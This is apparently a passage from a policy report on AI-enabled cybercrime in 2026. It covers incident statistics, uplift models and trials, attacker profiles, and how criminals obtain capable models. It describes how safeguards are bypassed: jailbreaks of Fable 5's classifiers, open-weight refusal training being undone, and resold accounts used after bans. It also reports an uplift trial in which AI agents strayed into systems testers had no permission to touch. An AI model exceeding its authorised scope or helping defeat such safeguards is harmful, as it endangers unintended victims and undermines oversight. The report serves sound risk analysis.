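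Security firms have published figures that measure different things. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October, which people in the industry call "Black October". Claims Journal published the results in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), and some of them are below.

| Firm | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
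| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Five times as many, with no stated period of comparison |
| Sygnia | Cyber attacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on a year earlier, with severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on a year earlier |
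| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents | Flat on a year earlier |

Calls for help can rise faster than attacks, because a victim that one firm turns away will probably call another, and several firms may then record requests about the same attack. On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, reported that ransomware gangs had just returned from their usual summer lull, so some increase over the rest of 2026 was likely without AI. Comparing October with the previous October accounts for the lull, but not for longer-term growth. The increase at Booz Allen Hamilton, for example, is about the same as the yearly growth in Canadian ransomware incidents before 2025.

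Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, began by reporting that breaches had doubled in a year, but many of the firms surveyed put the increase at between 30 and 100 per cent, and two saw none. The survey therefore does not support a single figure for the industry. It still points to a real increase, because most of the firms saw large rises, several of them well above the trend.

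Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven a day (under 200 a month) in the spring. The figure counts reports from affected organisations, not separate attacks. If an intruder enters a company that stores data for a hundred others, many of those clients may file reports too. Nippon.com reported suspicions that many of the breaches involved AI, but the number of reports alone cannot confirm this.

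### Criminals, states and unknown attackers

For most of the autumn's best-known cases, nobody has publicly established whether the attackers were criminals or working for a state. In October somebody broke into the European Commission's systems, reportedly with the tool described in the FBI's first notice. The FBI has found that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use this tool, so its use doesn't show which kind of attacker was responsible. Kobie reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said an attack in November on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, had used AI. The Canadian government also said that AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. These cases are evidence that attackers using AI can reach government bodies, but they are little evidence of what criminals can do or want.

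The largest reported loss, $6 billion stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, is just as hard to classify. Reuters included the theft in its account of Black October but didn't name the thieves or explain what part AI had played. They could have been state hackers rather than ordinary criminals, since North Korea's state hackers also steal cryptocurrency on a large scale. Anyone who cites the $6 billion as the cost of AI-enabled crime is assuming that AI was essential to the theft and that no state was behind it.

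The extortion scheme of August 2025 remains the clearest public case because Anthropic could see both the criminal purpose and what the model did. Criminal gangs were clearly behind the many ransomware attacks that security firms handled in October, but the firms have not published evidence of AI's role in each attack. None of these cases involved a known terrorist group.

### How anyone knows that AI took part

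The best evidence is a developer's record of what a user asked a model to do. Google connected one such record with a real attack. An unidentified user used Gemini to search for email addresses and account details, and soon afterwards somebody sent fake emails to all of those accounts in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence industry. More often, a developer sees the requests but not the victim, so it can be confident that AI was used but unsure whether the attack succeeded.

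Developers have no usage records when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer. If attackers keep moving to those models, studies like Anthropic's will cover a shrinking share of attackers. The number of banned accounts might then fall only because attackers had switched models.

Evidence from victims' systems is usually weaker. The FBI looks for intruders who make decisions faster than people do and adjust quickly when something fails. Ordinary automated tools are also fast, though they adapt less well. Investigators sometimes find traces of a particular AI tool, but security testers use the same tools legitimately. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 control panels visible on the internet between June and November for the tool in the FBI's first notice. Some belonged to researchers and testers, so the count indicates how widely the tool has spread but doesn't measure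 attacks. CrowdStrike had better evidence in the Argentine case, because Loui could describe the instructions the attacker gave the agent.

Investigators are also more likely to notice some attacks than others. NCSC officials found that current tools are noisy and so easy to detect. Defenders may therefore catch a higher proportion of clumsy attacks by AI agents than of quiet attacks by people, and overestimate AI's share of all attacks. But a careful criminal who uses a model only to write code or choose a victim may leave no sign of it, which would lead to an underestimate, and nobody knows which error is larger.

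Even with proof that AI took part, the attack might not have needed it. The weaknesses the NCSC saw were familiar ones that a competent person with enough time could have exploited. The agents may have contributed mainly by making smaller victims worth attacking, as Meserole expected. Testing that requires estimating how many attacks would have happened without them.

Commercial interests also affect these figures. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reported in April that 87 per cent of security professionals were seeing more AI-driven threats. Darktrace sells protection against such threats, and its survey measured impressions. Five months later, Martin reported that no rise in attacks had yet matched the rise in patches. Anthropic's incentives are more mixed, because reports of misuse embarrass the company but also advertise the power of its models and its vigilance in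 policing them. The findings from Sophos and Huntress deserve some extra weight because both firms would have benefited from reporting a surge and did not. But each firm sees only its own customers, so these findings don't show that others invented a surge.

### Attempts, successes and losses

The evidence is strongest for a rise in attempted attacks. Agents can test many systems cheaply and without breaks, and the agencies' descriptions are consistent with attackers using them this way. Successful attacks may not rise in proportion. Suppose a gang used to attack 100 companies and get into five. If agents let it attack 1,000 and get into 20, its attempts have risen tenfold and its victims fourfold, although its success rate has fallen from 5 to 2 per cent.

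There is also good evidence that successful break-ins have increased. Japan's regulator counted breaches, and many of the security firms' cases began after an intruder had got in. But while Rapid7's total incidents rose by 41 per cent, its severe incidents stayed level. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at the firm, said that lower-level intrusions were spiking and was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. If other firms have seen the same pattern, the autumn brought many more minor intrusions and about the usual number of severe ones.

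Attackers did not cause all of the disruption. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Sabin reported that one security team then spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work. Officials attributed most of the recent outages at US agencies and on Microsoft's platforms to technical faults, and Johnson reported that the rush to install patches appeared to have caused some of them. AI contributed to some of these problems, but counting them as cyber attacks would exaggerate what criminals have done.

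The evidence is weakest on losses. None of the agencies has published a total for the autumn, and many victims keep ransom payments secret. Losses may rise more slowly than break-ins, because a gang still has to turn access into money. Guy Segal, Sygnia's chief executive, told Reuters that when an American firm tried to pay a ransomware gang, the gang said it was too busy and asked the firm to wait. If other gangs are equally busy, the shortage of labour is now in collecting ransoms rather than breaking in. That may not protect victims for long, because the criminal whom Anthropic caught in 2025 was already using Claude to set ransoms and write the demands.

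## How much AI adds to an attacker's power

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with AI and what the same attacker could do without it. Criminals without AI can still search the web, download free tools, buy stolen passwords and hire specialists. A model that only replaces a cheap purchase on a criminal market therefore adds little, however impressive its work looks. Most of the tests described so far measured what models can do, and most of the autumn's figures counted attacks. Neither measures uplift, because neither shows what the same attackers would have achieved without AI.

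### Four numbers that multiply

AI can increase harm by bringing in new attackers, by letting each of them make more attempts, by making each attempt likelier to succeed, or by making each success more damaging. These effects multiply:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose that 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, that 5 per cent succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. Expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts per group and raises the success rate to 7.5 per cent, harm rises to $150 million, an uplift of 3. If it also draws in another 50 groups, harm reaches $225 million, an uplift of 4.5.

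In this example, the attacks and the type of victim stayed the same, and none of the four numbers more than doubled. So even if British officials are right that the autumn's attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, harm could still have grown several times over.

The formula adds up separate losses. It doesn't account for many victims failing at once and making each other's losses worse, so a large uplift in ordinary crime is not in itself a threat to an economy.

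### Nine attacks, with and without AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to nine kinds of attack and grades the attackers on a scale developed at RAND, which runs from amateurs to the best units of the most capable states.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected harm with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Invoice fraud against small firms | Higher, with the largest rise of the nine |
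| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Theft of passwords to sell to other gangs | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Flooding a company's online services with traffic | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
| Leading state hackers | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher |
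| Leading state hackers | Sabotage of a much larger electricity company | Higher |
| A top state's best unit | Espionage against a weapons maker | Lower |

For each attack, the researchers first estimated the harm without useful AI. For ransomware against smaller firms, they assumed ten gangs each making 200 attacks a year, a success rate of 6.4 per cent and a loss of about $0.8 million per successful attack, or roughly $102 million a year in total. Ransom makes up only about a fifth of that loss, and the rest is the victims' cost of recovery.

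An attack's chance of success can be estimated by dividing it into steps and multiplying the chances of getting through each one. Small improvements at each step can therefore compound. In an attack with seven steps, raising the chance of getting through each step from 70 to 80 per cent raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from about 8 to about 21 per cent.

To estimate what AI would change, the researchers approached 43 cyber security experts, nine of whom took part in a Delphi study. In this method, experts make estimates alone, discuss their reasons, and then revise their estimates alone. The process is slow, and the nine experts covered only ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight attacks, the researchers simulated experts by having one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five kinds of specialist. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

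With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine cases. It rose significantly further with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two sets of security tests the researchers used. No single one of the four numbers explained the rise in all cases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the rise, partly because the simulated experts thought extra attempts would attract the police.

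Murray and colleagues also found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the uplift from AI. Amateurs gained most, but the gains did not shrink steadily as skill increased. However, the simulated experts doubted that AI could help with the most sophisticated attacks. They thought it could not yet give meaningful help with the advanced exploits needed against a large electricity company, and that it might mislead elite spies or slow them down. The human experts considered only the mid-level gang, and some doubted that AI would be better than skilled people at moving through a network.

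The fall in the espionage estimate is weak evidence that AI made spies less effective, because part of the fall comes from the method. The original estimates allowed for a small chance of very high values, which raised their average. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges, so the average fell even where they expected little change.

The numbers are also extremely uncertain. For ransomware against smaller firms, the simulated experts' most likely figure with late-2025 AI was $103 million a year, almost the same as the rough estimate without AI. But their range ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion, and the high end raised the average. The human experts expected much larger increases for the same attack, in places more than ten times as large, so the other eight estimates may be too low. But the researchers also assumed that attackers had AI without working safeguards and that defenders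 did not respond, which both push the estimates up. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

### Estimates that events have overtaken

In this study, "current" AI means the models of October 2025. It takes the best scores at that time to be 55 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench, which uses flaws from real software. No model had yet completed any of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks.

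The doubt about advanced exploits is now clearly out of date, because GPT-6 Astra, guided by experts, has built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The simulated experts also held that a properly divided network would stop an intruder however capable the AI was. The Zero Energy results make this much harder to assume, though they do not refute it. The low weight given to extra attempts also looks doubtful, because officials described attacks in the autumn as cheaper and more persistent.

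The study's estimates for a hypothetical AI that solves every task probably fit today's best models better than its estimates for "current" AI. The "current" estimates, which are based on October 2025, may still be close for many criminals, because the autumn's attackers often used older or cheaper models.

AI agents now do better on tests, but breaking into networks more easily does not directly change the problems of money and trust that the human experts raised. One expert argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware scheme is being accepted by the people who run it. LockBit, a group that rented its ransomware to other criminals, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Newcomers could work independently with old ransomware that anyone can download, but victims may not take an unknown gang's threats seriously. The size of a ransom depends on what the victim can afford, and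 whether the victim pays often depends on company policy.

### A trial with forty people

In an uplift trial, researchers give AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. Such a trial can replace some of these guesses with measurements. For *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 people to act as security testers and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use a widely available AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the same test network, and earned points for the number and severity of the weaknesses they could prove.

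Participants with AI averaged 66 points, against 27 for those without. Thirteen of the 20 with AI reached the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. If reaching that network counts as success, the success rate rose from 15 to 65 per cent, which would multiply expected harm by about 4.3 if nothing else changed. The groups were too small to estimate that multiple precisely, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI cost about 5 per cent of the $150 each participant earned.

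When the researchers ran the same agent by itself, it scored 76, more than the average participant who used it, but it never reached the internal network. It kept working on a system that had many weaknesses but offered no way further in. Some participants noticed when the agent was stuck like this and sent it elsewhere. The agent told one participant that it had run out of options, but the participant asked it to keep looking and it eventually got through. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped.

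The agent also made attacks harder to control. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI strayed into systems they had no permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without it. In a criminal attack, the same tendency could spread the damage to victims the attackers didn't choose, and a gang could do large-scale harm by accident.

### Novices or skilled teams?

Some people worry most that AI will let amateurs do an expert's work, and others that it will let a single expert do the work of a hundred. There is some evidence for each view of who gains most from AI.

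The trial suggests that AI helped ordinary testers much more than the best ones. The groups with and without AI were similar at the start, but the median score was 56.5 with AI and 13 without it. The highest score was 135 with AI and 158 without it, although each of these came from only one person. All 40 participants got into the outer part of the network, so none can have been a complete beginner, and the result may not apply to beginners.

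Evidence about real beginners comes mostly from hacking competitions. In a live contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), 64 per cent of participants who reported little security expertise but a lot of AI expertise achieved intermediate or high scores. Of those who reported little of either, 85 per cent completed at most one challenge. AI seems to have replaced some of the missing security knowledge, but only for people who knew how to use it. However, participants rated their own expertise, and those who were good with AI may have had other advantages.

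*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one researcher, a systems engineer with no hacking experience, who solved four of five competition challenges using an unfamiliar AI security tool. This shows that an amateur can succeed with AI help, but one systems engineer's results are weak evidence of how most amateurs would do.

Competition scores may also overstate novices' skill. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), agents now reliably solve some kinds of challenge in live contests, so a novice's score may mostly reflect the agent's ability. Some competitors object that such wins are unfair because they skip the struggle through which people gain practical knowledge. That knowledge also matters in crime, because a novice who has never learned how networks behave will find it hard to tell when an agent is wrong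 to give up.

Skilled attackers can catch such errors and build software that runs many agents at once. The highest scorers in the live contest generally reported expertise in both security and AI. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, the user with the highest risk score was a state group that had used its own software to link the stages of an attack.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "most" in two senses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of 1,000 novices and ten skilled teams makes ten attempts a year, and that AI raises the novices' success rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent and the teams' from 20 to 40 per cent.

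| | 1,000 novices | Ten skilled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without AI | 10 | 20 |
| Successes with AI | 100 | 40 |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Added harm | $9 million | $100 million |

Novices gain the most from AI relative to what they could do before, and they cause most of the additional break-ins. Skilled teams cause most of the additional harm, so a finance ministry would worry more about them, although a police force that has to answer every call would notice the novices.

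So neither claim holds in general, which fits the mixed pattern Murray and colleagues found. The balance probably depends on the target. Against weak systems, an agent may need so little guidance that a novice can do nearly as well as an expert, as in the Argentine attack, where the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions. Skilled people still add more when the target is better defended, but the Astra models got through a hardened network without human help, so that contribution is likely to shrink as agents improve. Skill in choosing victims, laundering money and avoiding arrest may then separate the dangerous groups from the rest.

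### Saying who the attacker is

The 40-person trial is informative about an individual with eight hours and a few dollars' worth of AI, but much less so about a gang of ten with three months and $1 million. The same problem affects the tests developers run before releasing a model. Zhang argues that developers should specify the attacker in advance, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise, two companies can both report that a model adds little risk while assuming quite different attackers.

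Zhang proposes a profile with six parts: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each part has four or five levels with fairly concrete boundaries. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Unlike a label such as "low-skilled", a profile can also describe a lopsided group, such as a small extremist cell with little money but deep knowledge and a lot of patience.

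Most of the levels are based on existing theories, such as those of how people acquire skills, but the levels for money and time come from records of real attackers. In a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in today's money, and large ransomware campaigns have cost between $1 million and $10 million. The evidence on time is weaker. It covers planning before an attack for terrorists, but the time between entering a network and being noticed for hackers, so the same level can mean different things for the two groups.

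Profiles would change how testers run a test. Suppose a model completes an attack in one run out of ten. An attacker with enough time and money for five independent runs has a 41 per cent chance of at least one success, and one with enough for 100 is almost certain to succeed. The 10 per cent figure alone doesn't give either attacker's chance of success. Profiles would also show when a limit no longer matters. Someone in the lowest money band could now pay for five typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy, if they could get the model without its safeguards.

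Exact profiles of attackers matter most for open-weight models, because a developer that has misjudged the attacker cannot withdraw the model after releasing it. But Zhang found that major developers of such models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published descriptions of the attackers they have in mind.

A profile describes what a group can do, but not how many such groups exist or whether they want to attack anyone. Without that information, a developer could not calculate the expected harm, even after measuring precisely how much a model helps a six-person cell.

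## How criminal and terrorist groups could get capable models

A criminal or terrorist group could get a capable model in four ways. It could use an account with the company that runs the model, download an open-weight model, steal the weights of a closed one, or train its own model on a better model's answers (distillation). Criminals have used accounts and open-weight models in real attacks. The public evidence of distillation concerns AI companies, and there is no well-documented case of criminals stealing a frontier model's weights. No known case involves a terrorist group, though little would stop one from using an account or an open-weight model.

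| Route | Known users | What developers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or resold accounts | Criminals and states | Check identities, monitor use, block requests, ban accounts, keep the strongest abilities for vetted users | People can lie, buy someone else's access or trick the safeguards |
| Open-weight models | Criminals | Train the model to refuse, delay the release of the weights | Users can undo the training, and nobody can recall the model |
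| Stolen weights | No known criminal case | Guard the weights | A single theft is permanent |
| Distilled copies | AI companies, according to US officials | Detect and block bulk collection of answers | The original developer has no control over the copy |

### Accounts

The easiest way to get a capable model is to pay for access to a commercial one. A criminal who extorted at least 17 organisations in 2025 used Anthropic's programming agent, and British officials reported in November that attackers were buying access to commercial models from illegal resellers. Identity checks do little against resale because they cover only the person who opened the account. If the provider bans an account, the attacker can buy another.

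Developers therefore also check what customers ask for. Anthropic has described in unusual detail how it does this for Fable 5, a model it released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a small number of vetted partners may use, but it has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems, called classifiers, read each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless too, so someone who finds a small gap in them will usually get only harmless help.

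A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. A minor one unlocks only things Anthropic was blocking as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic expects somebody eventually will. It has begun to draft a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily other people could discover it.

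Wide safety margins annoy customers because they block many innocent requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It would block about 100 innocent requests for every malicious one it caught. Many of the people affected would be programmers and security staff, whose work looks most like an attacker's. A developer that loses those customers to a competitor has a reason to loosen its classifiers.

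### The June 2026 export restriction

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter to Anthropic. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign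 military intelligence* (2026). The reported concern was more about states than about criminals or terrorists.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report.

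If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic ran the tests itself, though more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. The tests could not rule out a more serious, unreported jailbreak. Anthropic had written on 22 May that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards to release such a model, and it released Fable 5 less than three weeks later. It had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and the American and British governments had helped to test the safeguards.

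The legal basis for the order was also doubtful. The Commerce Department used a power from a 2018 law on exports of emerging technology, apparently for the first time. Export control experts pointed out that customers use these models remotely without receiving a copy, and that the export rules do not cover remote access. S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and that a senior Commerce official told Congress no such review was required.

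The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless programming. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, at the government's request.

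The order shut out defenders along with everyone else. It had no effect on open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

### Project Glasswing and trusted access

Developers can control access more narrowly by giving the strongest cyber abilities only to people with a good reason to want them. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing by choosing organisations that maintain important software. According to Anthropic, the June expansion brought in organisations from more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic has also promised to share what it learns with the rest of the industry. Security professionals outside the project can apply to a separate programme, which lifts some safeguards on Anthropic's less powerful models.

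The partners' early results were impressive. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model reported 6,202 flaws as serious. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 per cent were real but only 62 per cent were serious, so the model evidently overrates the severity of flaws much more often than it reports flaws that do not exist.

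Repairs went more slowly. By then, Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. The project was only weeks old, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

Outsiders have found it hard to check the totals. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of a flaw until users have installed the patch, since publishing them sooner would help attackers. But this does not explain the discrepancies in its published records. After five months, the security firm VulnCheck found that the project's public lists were inconsistent with each other and did not add up to the 421 fixes Anthropic had claimed. VulnCheck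 still thought such tools were very valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

OpenAI lets defenders apply for access to models with fewer restrictions. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May. The public gets GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards. Approved defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malicious software or checking that a patch works, though it should still refuse to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure can use GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI designed this version to be more permissive about risky tasks such as authorised break-in tests, not to be much more capable.

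Applicants may have to prove their identity and describe their organisation and planned work, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warns that approval is not automatic. Under the programme's later name, Daybreak, OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen security more widely. Individuals with the most permissive access must protect their accounts against phishing, because a criminal who stole such an account would get the same access. In May, OpenAI had much less to report than Anthropic did, writing that early testers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber to confirm serious vulnerabilities and promising details later.

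Vetting can more easily establish a customer's identity than whether the customer has permission to attack a particular system. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs more certainty about both before it widens access. Each new partner also brings more employees who could misuse the model or lose control of an account. But a small scheme leaves out most of the organisations that need protection, and those organisations benefit only when they install patches that others produce.

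### Stolen weights and distilled copies

All these controls depend on the developer keeping the weights secure. Someone who stole them could run the model with no classifier, no monitoring and no risk of a ban, and the developer could not undo the theft. The best-known leak happened in 2023, when somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. The leak shows how quickly leaked weights can spread, but not how hard it would be to steal weights from a laboratory that shares them with nobody.

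To prevent theft, developers can limit which employees and machines have access to the weights and watch for large transfers of data. They can't remove all access, because some people and machines need it for the model to work. A state is more likely than a gang to steal the weights, since it can recruit insiders and wait. A gang would also need powerful computers to run the model, although it could rent them. The danger to the public would rise sharply if a thief sold or published the weights, because the model would then be as available as any open-weight model.

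Distillation is a way to copy a strong model without a break-in. A developer sends the model many questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that AI companies based in China were doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the US government's science adviser had accused one of them, Moonshot AI, of distilling Anthropic's models. These accusations come from a government competing with China in AI, and they concern companies rather than criminal or terrorist groups.

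A gang has little reason to distil a frontier model itself, because training is expensive and takes expertise, and a gang can download a distilled model if a company releases one. Distillation matters here mainly because it could help open-weight models catch up with frontier models sooner. Safeguards may limit this, since a student model cannot learn from answers that are missing from the teacher model's output. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was so much weaker than the best American models at building exploits. That would make sense if classifiers had blocked the relevant answers.

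### Open-weight models

Open-weight models suit criminals who want no supervision. In September the strongest one for cyber tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights on safety grounds. A researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) thought no Chinese laboratory had publicly done so before. Z.ai had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work.

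Screening and monitoring protect only the copies of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai runs itself. On anyone else's computer, the main protection is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can often reverse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple methods that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers have had similar results with other open-weight models. In joint British and American tests in July, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refused none of the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks.

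Price is not much of an obstacle. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on a simulated network cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). It is therefore largely true that criminals can already get capable models, and probably true of terrorists too, if "capable" means as good as the best closed models of several months ago.

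### How much time restriction buys

The usual argument for restricting a model is that it gives defenders time to prepare. If an equally good open-weight model will appear in six months, defenders who get the restricted model now have six months to find and patch flaws before criminals can use a comparable model to look for them. The value of a scheme such as Glasswing then depends on how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones and on what defenders do in the meantime.

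Recent estimates mostly put open-weight models four to eight months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. In July the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. *SoK* (2026), a November review of AI research on software vulnerabilities, found a typical lag of about eight months across twelve security benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated in May that the average lag in general ability was only four months.

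The newest result comes from the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the institute's hardest one. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Open-weight models have now repeated the large jump that closed models made in the spring, which the institute had cautioned in July might not happen.

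The answer also depends on whether testers count a first success or reliable success as catching up. Kimi K3 came out in July, little more than three months after Mythos Preview, and also completed The Last Ones, the institute's small, weakly defended network, so by the first standard it caught up very quickly. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by the institute and its American counterpart, reports that the model succeeded in only one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models managed six or seven. On ExploitBench, it never achieved full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. *SoK* found a similar pattern in vulnerability research, where open-weight models took about a year to match the first system to find and confirm flaws at an expert standard. Attackers who can easily retry may care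 most about the first success, but those who need a reliable tool will have to wait longer.

Officials' forecasts have held up fairly well. On 4 June, Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported that Andrew Strait, a senior official at the AI Security Institute, thought open models might be only five to seven months behind. Mythos Preview was announced in April, so that implied a match between September and November. GLM-5.3 was available by September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a later Mythos model in November. Computer Weekly quoted the Five Eyes agencies as warning that the timeline was months rather than years, but that warning was too vague to test in the same way and was not specifically about open-weight models.

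If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind frontier models, one as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, would arrive between March and July 2027. This projection is based on only a few models, and one slow or unusually good release could shift it by months.

The time defenders gain differs somewhat from the lag between releases. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of withholding weights, separates that lag from the time an attacker takes to switch models and the time it takes to put an attack or a fix into practice. Many criminals were still using older models this autumn, so the real delay may be longer than the lag. But defenders are often slow to install patches, which reduces what they gain from the delay.

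Competition between developers of closed models can shorten the delay too. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public just over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two models did about equally well in the AI Security Institute's tests. A criminal with an OpenAI account then needed only to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards to use similar capabilities. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public still mattered, but after April much of the protection depended on OpenAI's classifiers.

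### The dispute over open weights

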